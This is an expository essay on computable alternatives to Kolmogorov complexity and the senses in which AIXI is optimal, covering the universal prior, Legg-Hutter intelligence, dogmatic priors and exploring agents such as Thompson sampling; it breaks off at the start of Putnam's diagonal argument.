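# Computable alternatives to Kolmogorov complexity as proxies for intelligence, and whether they are optimal as AIXI is

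## Kolmogorov complexity, AIXI and the idea of a proxy for intelligence

Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a piece of data. It matters to the theory of artificial intelligence because it gives a learner a general way to choose between explanations, by giving more credence to those with shorter programs. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in the early 2000s, applies this preference in every decision, and it is optimal in a precise but limited sense. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can run AIXI as Hutter defined it, and several researchers have proposed computable measures to use instead.

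### Many hypotheses, one past

All of these measures address the problem of choosing among rules that fit the same data equally well. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with a question from intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10, on the rule that the number in position $k$ is $2k$. But the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. More generally, adding $c(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$ to $2k$ leaves the first four numbers unchanged for any $c$ and makes the fifth $10+24c$, which can be any number. Infinitely many rules therefore fit the first four numbers perfectly, and those numbers alone cannot determine the fifth.

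So a learner needs something besides fit to choose between hypotheses. It cannot measure in advance which hypothesis will be right about new cases, but it can measure properties that a hypothesis has now, such as its length. As Bennett (2023) writes in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, "A proxy is meant to estimate one thing by measuring another." Here, a proxy is a quantity that a learner uses to rank hypotheses that fit the past equally well by how likely they are to be right about new cases. In Bennett's formal version, any function that assigns a number to each hypothesis counts as a proxy, and the learner picks a hypothesis with the highest number among those that fit. Most of these functions are useless, for example one that counts the vowels in a hypothesis.

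Even a good proxy can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note in the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A dim player who missed the pattern might answer "No" and live, though nobody would call that the more intelligent answer. A claim that one proxy beats another is therefore a claim about averages or probabilities, and an average needs a weighting over the situations the learner might be in. Much of the disagreement about proxies is about that weighting.

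### Program length and its limits

Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" exact. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, a machine that can run any program. The complexity of a binary string $x$ is

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\},$$

where $p$ ranges over programs, themselves binary strings, $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits, and $U(p)=x$ means that the machine halts with output $x$ when it runs $p$. The usual definition also requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where a program ends.

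A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, and each program outputs at most one string. Therefore, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

The definition depends on the choice of universal machine $U$, but by the *invariance theorem*, changing the machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. If $U'$ is another universal machine, some program $q$ makes $U'$ simulate $U$. Putting $q$ in front of any program for $U$ gives a program for $U'$ with the same output, so a string's complexity on $U'$ is at most $\ell(q)$ bits greater than on $U$. Swapping the machines in this argument gives a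 bound in the other direction.

However, the constant can be very large. For any string $s$ of a million random bits, we can build a machine that prints $s$ when it reads the one-bit program 0, and behaves exactly like $U$ after reading a 1. This machine is universal, the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit, and $s$ now has complexity 1. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for "reasonable" machines. Sterkenburg (2026) is less comfortable, noting in *Solomonoff Induction* that the difference per symbol between two machines fixed in advance vanishes as a sequence grows, but can be any size if someone may choose the machines after seeing the string.

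A worse problem is that $K$ is not computable, meaning that no program halts with the correct value of $K(x)$ for every $x$. Suppose there were such a program. A second program could use it as a subroutine to go through all strings in order of length, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds one million. Such a string exists, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. If the subroutine and the search loop take 10,000 bits, and the number one million takes 20 bits, or about 40 in a form that marks its own end, then the second program is about 10,040 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction, so the subroutine cannot exist. If the subroutine were longer, a larger threshold would give the same result, since a number grows far faster than the space needed to write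 it.

$K(x)$ can still be approximated from above, as Hutter (2003) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. One can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and record the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. This length never increases, and it eventually reaches $K(x)$. But no one can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print $x$ or may run forever. A quantity is called *limit-computable* if a program's guesses converge to it, even if nothing signals when they have reached it.

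### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field, turned program length into probabilities in 1964. Imagine feeding $U$ a program made of fair coin flips. A particular program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its chance. Solomonoff's *universal prior* gives a string $x$ the probability that the output of this randomly programmed machine begins with $x$:

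$$\xi(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(x)}.$$

Here $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$, and the sum runs over minimal programs, those with no unneeded bits at the end. The inequality holds because the shortest program for $x$ contributes one term of the sum.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive the halving of probability with each bit from indifference between the bit's two values. Their example shows that indifference fixes the probabilities only once someone has chosen a code. A box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables, and then apples from oranges, gives the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with one letter per object gives each of them 1/3.

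Learning with this prior is just a process of elimination. For a calculation by hand, suppose that only three programs exist and that the data are a 1 followed by a 0, arriving one bit at a time.

| Program | Length | Output | Prior weight | Share after 1 | Share after 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 bits | 1111… | 1/8 | 8/13 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1010… | 1/16 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| C | 6 bits | 10111… | 1/64 | 1/13 | 1/5 |

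After the first 1, all three programs still fit, and the learner gives probability 8/13, about 0.62, to another 1, because that is A's share. The next bit is 0, which refutes A. The weights of B and C are still 1/16 and 1/64, and dividing each by their sum, 5/64, gives shares of 4/5 and 1/5. Both programs print a 1 in third place, so that bit leaves the shares unchanged. For the fourth bit, B prints a 0 and C prints a 1, so the learner expects a 0 with probability 0.8. This 4-to-1 preference comes entirely from the proxy, because B and C fit the data equally well and C is two bits longer. If the fourth bit turns out to be 1, B is refuted too, and C is the only program left, despite its length.

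The learner here keeps every program consistent with the data and combines their predictions in proportion to their weights, whereas Bennett's formal learner uses a proxy to select a single hypothesis. Guarantees for one procedure therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

For the voting procedure there is a strong guarantee. Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution behind the data, and suppose only that $\mu$ is computable. Solomonoff proved that

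$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t}))^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + c.$$

The prediction error at time $t$ is the squared difference between the probability that the universal prior gives to the next bit being 0, after the earlier bits $x_{<t}$, and the true probability. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this error over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. Summed over all time, the expected error is at most about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, plus a constant $c$ that does not depend on $\mu$. Because this infinite sum of non-negative terms is finite, the terms must shrink to zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

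If the true distribution has a program of 1,000 bits, then, ignoring the constant, the total expected squared error cannot exceed about 347, so at most about 35,000 predictions can have an expected squared error of 0.01 or more. The theorem does not limit when those predictions occur. For data without any randomness, Hutter (2001) proved in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* that the number of wrong guesses over an infinite future is at most about 1.39 times $K(\mu)$, which is fewer than 1,400 in this example.

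The guarantee comes from a property called *dominance*, and any substitute for $K$ needs its own source for such a guarantee. Up to a constant factor, the universal prior is a weighted sum $\xi$ over a very broad class of distributions that includes all the computable ones, with weight $w_\mu = 2^{-K(\mu)}$ on each distribution $\mu$. Dominance means that $\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every $x$, which holds because $w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ is one term of that sum. So $\ln(\mu(x)/\xi(x))$ is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Its expected value is the sum, over all time steps, of the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities, and relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference. The expected sum of squared differences is therefore at most half of $\ln(1/w_\mu) = K(\mu)\ln 2$, which is the bound.

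That argument uses simplicity only in its last line. Any positive weights would do, with $\tfrac12\ln(1/w_\mu)$ as the bound. Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to doubt that the theory supports Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data, because the bound follows from dominance and it is unclear what simplicity adds. That seems right as a reading of the theorem. The bound guarantees fast learning if the truth has a short program, but it is not evidence that the truth has one. In defence of $2^{-K}$, one cannot give infinitely many hypotheses equal positive weight. The weights have to shrink towards zero along any list of hypotheses, and program length is at least a principled way to order the list.

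### From prediction to action

AIXI extends this scheme from an observer to an agent that acts. In each cycle $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$, then the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. In an example from Legg and Hutter, two coins are tossed, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time, while each of the other two guesses is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, it has to notice the bias and adapt.

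If the agent knew the environment's probabilities, choosing actions would be ordinary planning. AIXI does not know them, and puts the universal prior in their place. In the notation of *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later survey by Hutter, its action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

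The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
- $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ is what the universal machine outputs when it runs $q$ and feeds it the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that reproduce every observation and reward so far and also continue with the particular future under consideration. The sum of their weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the (unnormalised) probability of that future.
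- $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward in that future, from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$.
- Each $\sum_{o r}$ adds up over everything the environment might return in a cycle, and each $\max$ assumes that the agent will then take the best action open to it.
- $\arg\max_{a_k}$ picks the present action for which the whole expression is largest.

AIXI weighs the rewards under all the surviving programs, not just the shortest. Suppose only B and C remain, now treated as environments, with shares of 4/5 and 1/5, and one cycle is left. Going left earns 0.2 under B and 0 under C, while going right earns 0 under B and 1 under C. The expected rewards are 0.16 for left and 0.20 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though left is better under B, the shorter program.

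The same ingredients yield a score for agents in general. Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalise it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, described by how it chooses actions given its history. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count for more. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's *Legg-Hutter intelligence*.

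If there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 6 bits, a specialist that earned 1 in the complex environment and 0 in the simple one would score 1/64, about 0.016. A generalist that earned 0.5 in both would score about 0.070. This weighting is why Legg and Hutter give a low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played one fairly complex game superbly and could do nothing else. AIXI attains the highest possible score, provided that the score and the agent use the same universal machine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter, still treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, while acknowledging that neither the agent nor the score is computable.

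The weighting in $\Upsilon$ is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, saying that the razor is generally considered rational and that intelligence tests reward its use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions across many environments but rejects this justification for the weighting. The argument from intelligence tests does seem weak, because it concerns what people call intelligent and gives little evidence that simple hypotheses are more often true.

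### Why compression became the proxy

The shortest program that outputs a file is also the file's smallest possible compressed version. A learner that ranks hypotheses by program length therefore ranks them by how well they compress past observations. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) argues, in deliberately simplified terms, that AIXI achieves its goals because it predicts well, and predicts well because it favours models with low Kolmogorov complexity, so it maximises intelligence by maximising compression.

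Claude Shannon's work of 1948 had already connected prediction with coding, without using Kolmogorov complexity. A symbol that a predictor expected with probability $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits to store, so better predictions make files shorter. In the table above, the learner gave probability 0.8 to a 0 in fourth place, so storing that 0 would take 0.32 bits, while storing a 1 would take 2.32. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces how researchers turned this connection into tests of machine intelligence, from Matthew Mahoney's text-compression test of 1999 to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards programs that shrink a file of Wikipedia text. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin stated the strongest version of this idea in 2006, when he wrote that "comprehension is compression!"

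Language models provide some empirical support for linking compression to intelligence. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites measurements by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which a model's compression rate correlates almost linearly with its performance on other tasks. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) starts from the premise of the Hutter Prize and tries to approximate the ideal compressor with a neural network. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) formally studies whether the link also holds in the other direction, so that any good compressor yields an accurate predictor of the next word. Some philosophers doubt that compression is the same as understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that Kepler's laws and a stenographer's shorthand both compress the record of planetary motion, but only Kepler's laws explain anything.

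The correlation between compression and capability across language models supports the claim that systems that compress well tend to be capable. It is at best indirect evidence for a separate claim, that among hypotheses that fit the same data, the shortest is the most likely to be right about new cases. Only the second claim makes compression a proxy in the sense defined above.

Bennett disputes that second claim, and also argues that because $K$ is incomputable, a computable theory of general intelligence needs a different proxy. Some researchers add a program's running time to its length, so that the search for the best program can end. Others measure code length within a restricted class of models, where a computer can find the shortest code. Bennett replaces length with "weakness", which measures how much a hypothesis leaves open. All of these are computable in principle, but Kolmogorov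 complexity has the advantage of Solomonoff's theorem, which covers every computable environment. The question is whether a computable measure can serve the same purpose, and with what guarantee.

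## In what sense AIXI is optimal

Hutter claimed early on that AIXI is "universally optimal", and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* suggests calling it "the most intelligent agent". But "optimal" can mean several things here. AIXI earns the highest expected reward under its own prior, which is based on Kolmogorov complexity. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning roughly that no other agent does better in some environment without doing worse in another, but every other agent is Pareto optimal too. An agent built like AIXI eventually acts as well as possible in some restricted classes of environments, but not in the class of all computable environments.

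These claims all compare the *values* of agents. Much of the literature discounts future rewards instead of fixing a last cycle, so a reward $r_k$ between 0 and 1 counts with a weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights add up to a finite number. The value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before time $t$, is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) := \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t := \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

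Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps every value between 0 and 1. With weights $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$, an agent that gets 1/2 in every step has value 0.5, and an agent that gets 0 now and 1/2 in every later step has value 0.45. $V_\nu^*(h)$ is the highest value that any agent can have in $\nu$ after $h$.

### The best average under its own prior

Let $\xi$ be the mixture of all computable environments under a universal prior, with weight $w_\nu$ on environment $\nu$. An agent's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments, $V_\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$. AIXI is defined as an agent that maximises this average, which Genewein and colleagues call the "precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". They add that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. In the earlier example with programs B and C, AIXI chose to go right, which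 earns nothing if B is the true environment.

This average is also the Legg-Hutter score on AIXI's own machine, so AIXI gets the top score because the test measures the same average that AIXI is defined to maximize. This is a real form of optimality and may well be the one we want, but its value depends entirely on the weights in the average.

### Pareto optimality, which every agent has

An agent is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other agent does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Because every weight is positive, an agent that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher weighted average, but no agent has a higher average than AIXI.

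Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights, but every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. If a rival beats an agent $\pi$ in some environment, the two must at some point take different actions after the same history. There is an environment that replays this history and then gives reward 1 for ever if the next action is $\pi$'s, and reward 0 for ever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, so it does not do at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere.

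The new environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It needs only finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes. An agent that always presses the same button is therefore Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) rejects the notion for this reason. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists it among AIXI's optimality results, which is correct but does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

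### Learning to act as well as possible

Another kind of optimality concerns the long run. An agent is *self-optimising* in a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward approaches the best achievable average as its lifetime grows. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any agent is self-optimising in a class, so is the Bayesian agent whose prior covers that class.

The theorem applies only if some agent is self-optimising in the class. Suppose that in one environment, going left in the first step brings reward 1 for ever and going right brings 0 for ever, and that in a second environment the two are swapped. Whichever way an agent goes first, it gets no reward in one of the environments, and if it tosses a coin it gets on average only half the available reward in each. Both environments are computable, so no agent is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments, and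 the theorem does not apply to AIXI there. It is useful for narrower classes. For example, Leike and Hutter cite a related result for *ergodic* Markov decision processes, environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In these environments, a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon grows without limit ends up acting optimally.

*Asymptotic optimality* is more forgiving, because it judges an agent only from where it now stands. The condition is that

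$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty$$

in every environment $\mu$ of the class, where $h_{<t}$ is the agent's own history. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap satisfies this, since nothing better is left to do. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions. In the strong version the gap itself shrinks to zero. In the weak version only its average over time does, so the agent may make infinitely many bad mistakes, provided that they take up a vanishing fraction of its time.

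Hutter conjectured that AIXI has the weak version in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior does. As Lattimore and Hutter explain, the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how that happens. An agent chooses between left and right at every step. Left always gives a reward of 1/2. Right gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$, and 1 from step $i$ onwards. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to right never giving a reward, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i$ (1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1). Its discount factor is 0.9.

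At step 0, exploring is worthwhile. With probability 1/4, going right already gives a reward of 1, and the agent gets that reward at every step. Otherwise, it loses one reward and returns to going left, for a value of 0.45. The average is $0.25 + 0.75\times 0.45 = 0.5875$, which is more than the 0.5 from always going left.

But suppose that the agent tries right at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that right will ever give the reward drops to 1/103. Even if one more try were certain to find the reward when it exists, that try would be worth only $\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never goes right again. With these numbers, a failed try at step 8 is already enough to end exploration, so the agent makes only finitely many tries. If right starts giving the reward after the last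 try, the agent keeps collecting 1/2 forever while 1 is available. The gap stays at 0.5, so the average gap cannot go to zero.

The agent in this example is right about everything it sees, and it correctly expects 1/2 from going left. Leike and Hutter point out that, in general, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own behaviour converges to the truth, but its beliefs about actions it does not take may stay wrong. Solomonoff's theorem does not help with this, because it guarantees good predictions only of the data that arrive, and the agent's choices determine which data those are.

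This failure also affects agents that are not Bayesian. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its discount function is computable. Suppose an environment gives reward 1/2 for going up and 0 for going down. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of down moves. Another computable environment looks the same to this agent, except that a long enough run of down moves earns reward 1 at every step afterwards. The agent never goes down for long enough to discover this, so it is not strongly optimal in the second environment.

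They also showed that no computable deterministic agent can have even the weak property, because an environment can run a copy of the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent takes. This limits every computable substitute for AIXI except those that randomise, which the proof does not cover.

### What a bad prior can do

The invariance theorem implies that changing the universal machine raises the bound on a predictor's errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee holds for AIXI by constructing two priors that are formally universal but make AIXI useless.

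The first, the *indifference prior*, is for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. If there are two actions, 0 and 1, an ordinary universal machine $U$ can be turned into a new machine $U'$ that reads the first $m$ bits of its program as a mask. $U'$ runs the rest of the program on $U$, but flips the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1.

Take $m=1$ and a program $p$ that pays 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. On $U'$ it turns up in two versions of equal length, and therefore of equal weight:

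| Program on $U'$ | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 followed by $p$ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 followed by $p$ | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The same cancellation happens for every program and every $m$. For any sequence of $m$ actions, the $2^m$ masks produce each possible altered sequence exactly once, so the expected rewards do not depend on what the agent does. Every agent is then optimal under this prior, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

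This example is rather artificial, because $U'$ has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and someone has to build it for a particular lifetime. The argument no longer applies if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps. Solomonoff prediction has a similar weakness, since a bound of $K(x)$ errors does not limit the number of errors in the first $m$ bits if the shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

The *dogmatic prior* is more troubling, because it needs no limit on the agent's lifetime and much less tampering with the machine. The construction starts with any computable agent $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$.

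1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives reward 0 for ever.
2. Form a new mixture, $\xi' := \tfrac12\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.
3. Let AIXI use $\xi'$. While it copies $\pi$, the environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict exactly the same observations and rewards, so no experience can shift the odds between them. They stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$.
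4. Compare the options. If AIXI deviates, it gets 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it keeps copying $\pi$, it expects whatever $\pi$ would earn under $\xi$. As long as that is more than $\varepsilon$, AIXI copies $\pi$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI assigns a probability of about 0.99 to disaster after any deviation from $\pi$, and it values deviating at no more than 0.0099. If the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right, then AIXI also gets a third right, while random guessing gets half. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can also play the same arm of a slot machine forever, whichever arm that is, provided the arm pays something on average.

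By Leike and Hutter's calculation, the dogmatic machine needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Those 7 bits raise a predictor's bound on wrong guesses by about ten over an infinite future, but they can make AIXI copy a bad agent for as long as that agent's expected future reward stays above 0.01. This contrast seems to me the most important result for anyone who wants to extend guarantees from prediction to action.

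### A rigged intelligence test

One can also leave AIXI alone and change the test. AIXI is not even limit-computable, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved, but its first action is still one particular action, and a short program can store it. Let $\nu$ now be the environment that gives reward 0 for ever after that first action, and reward 1 for ever after any other. Score agents with the mixture

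$$\xi' := 0.99\,\nu + 0.01\,\xi.$$

AIXI, which still plans with the original $\xi$, earns 0 from $\nu$. Even if it earned the maximum of 1 under $\xi$, its score under $\xi'$ would be $0.99\times 0 + 0.01\times 1 = 0.01$. An agent that starts with a different action earns 1 from $\nu$, so it scores at least 0.99 under $\xi'$, however little it earns under $\xi$.

The new test still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it is formally a Legg-Hutter test. An AIXI that planned with $\xi'$ would score very highly on it. For any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which its score is almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain", and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a universal machine.

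### The appeal to a natural machine

Defenders of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose these machines. A machine that makes AIXI expect harm from deviating from $\pi$ builds in an arbitrary assumption about the world, and being optimal relative to a natural machine would still mean something. Leike and Hutter also regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that the results are not really an obstacle. It says that the choice of machine encodes some knowledge, much as the choice of a language makes some concepts easier to express, and that no prior expresses ignorance perfectly. It also argues that an agent that declines a risky experiment is acting reasonably given its beliefs, and that because AIXI still learns from the data it receives, people can correct its misconceptions by giving it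 a suitable record of past interactions.

The last point is correct, since a single recorded deviation followed by a positive reward would completely refute the dogmatic environment. But someone other than AIXI would have to do the exploring and know which of AIXI's beliefs need correcting.

The larger difficulty is that no one has shown which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter simulators more likely. If this process had settled into stable long-run proportions, it would have given an objective ranking of machines, but it does not settle. One could instead accept only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, some reference machine with short programs, but choosing the reference machine raises the same problem. This test may also exclude too few machines, since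 a dogmatic machine for a simple $\pi$ passes it fairly easily.

Even if everyone agreed on a natural machine, there would still be no theorem that AIXI with that machine does well in, say, every slot-machine problem. Orseau's result also covers every fixed prior, so choosing a better machine cannot make AIXI asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues, who present the universal prior as motivated from first principles, concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that the remedy may be to train on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which is sensible advice but not a proof of optimality.

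### Agents that keep exploring

Some agents achieve asymptotic optimality by exploring more than a Bayesian would think worthwhile. The best-known method is *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the true one for long enough to cover nearly all of the discount weight, and then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, covering 99% of the weight takes 44 steps.

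In the left-or-right example, such an agent would occasionally draw an environment in which going right has begun to give reward, and would then go right and find out whether it has. The agent always gives the true environment some probability, so it keeps drawing that environment, and it tests false alternatives less often as those tests fail. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero whenever the true environment belongs to the countable class the agent considers. The result covers the class of all computable environments and holds for any choice of universal machine.

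The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not rule out recurring mistakes. In an example from the same paper, the agent keeps starting a pointless detour and finishing it instead of turning back. At a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the agent's value by at least 0.045 each time, and it happens infinitely often, though ever more rarely. Thompson sampling is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that does have this property. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not apply to Inq because Inq randomises. Inq's guarantee requires a bounded planning horizon, and the paper leaves open whether more farsighted agents can be strongly asymptotically optimal.

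Exploration can lose more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine with $n+1$ arms. The first arm pays $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown arm among the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. For small $\varepsilon$, a Bayesian agent pulls the first arm forever, while Thompson sampling tries $n/2$ arms on average before finding the best one. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the Bayesian agent loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 pulls compared with always pulling the best arm, and Thompson sampling loses about 500. Thompson sampling would need about 50,000 pulls to catch up with the Bayesian agent.

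Leike and colleagues prove that the average reward Thompson sampling loses per step approaches zero, but only for environments that let an agent recover from its mistakes, and under some conditions on the discounting. In environments with traps, asymptotic optimality gives the agent no reason to avoid them and even pushes it to check whether they contain something valuable.

Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this worry precise. If the true environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards for ever, then with probability 1, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

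The proof relies on the agent having to try everything infinitely often. If it gave up on some course of action after 1,000 attempts, it would be far from optimal in a computable environment that matches everything it has seen but gives maximal reward forever after attempt 1,001. So the agent has to keep trying, even things that might destroy it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 0.6%. A similar result holds for agents with the weak property, and Thompson sampling and Inq face the problem even without the assumption about rewards.

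Cohen and colleagues therefore consider AIXI's reluctance to explore reasonable, and they propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is guaranteed only to eventually do at least as well as the mentor. I think they are right that asymptotic optimality is a poor ideal for a world with real dangers. But that does not show that AIXI is optimal, because an agent with a dogmatic prior also refuses to explore, and for no good reason. Whether caution is sensible depends on the prior, which in turn depends on the choice of machine.

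### Four questions for any substitute

Since AIXI's own optimality is so qualified, a computable measure does not fail simply because it lacks some ideal guarantee. But a claim that it is optimal needs to answer the same questions:

- Optimal over which environments? Self-optimisation is possible in ergodic environments and impossible in the class of all computable ones, so a strong result may reflect a narrow class.
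- Under which weighting? AIXI can have the highest average under one universal prior and almost the lowest possible score under another. A uniform weighting is also a choice.
- By which measure of success? Predicting well, earning the most reward on average and eventually acting optimally are different achievements, and a proof of one may say little about the others.
- Relative to which language? For AIXI, this is the universal machine. Other measures depend on a class of models or a vocabulary, although Bennett claims that weakness avoids the kind of dependence that affects AIXI.

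## Why no computable predictor can be universal

Most of AIXI's problems arise because it has to act. A learner that only predicts with the universal prior still has Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers every computable source of data. No computable measure has this guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the proof in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define by formal rules how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

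### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam treated Carnap's project as the design of a learning machine and argued that a "cleverest possible" one cannot exist. Such a machine would have to eventually learn every computable pattern, meaning that the probability it assigns to the correct next bit rises above 1/2 and stays there. It would also have to be computable, because otherwise nobody could build it.

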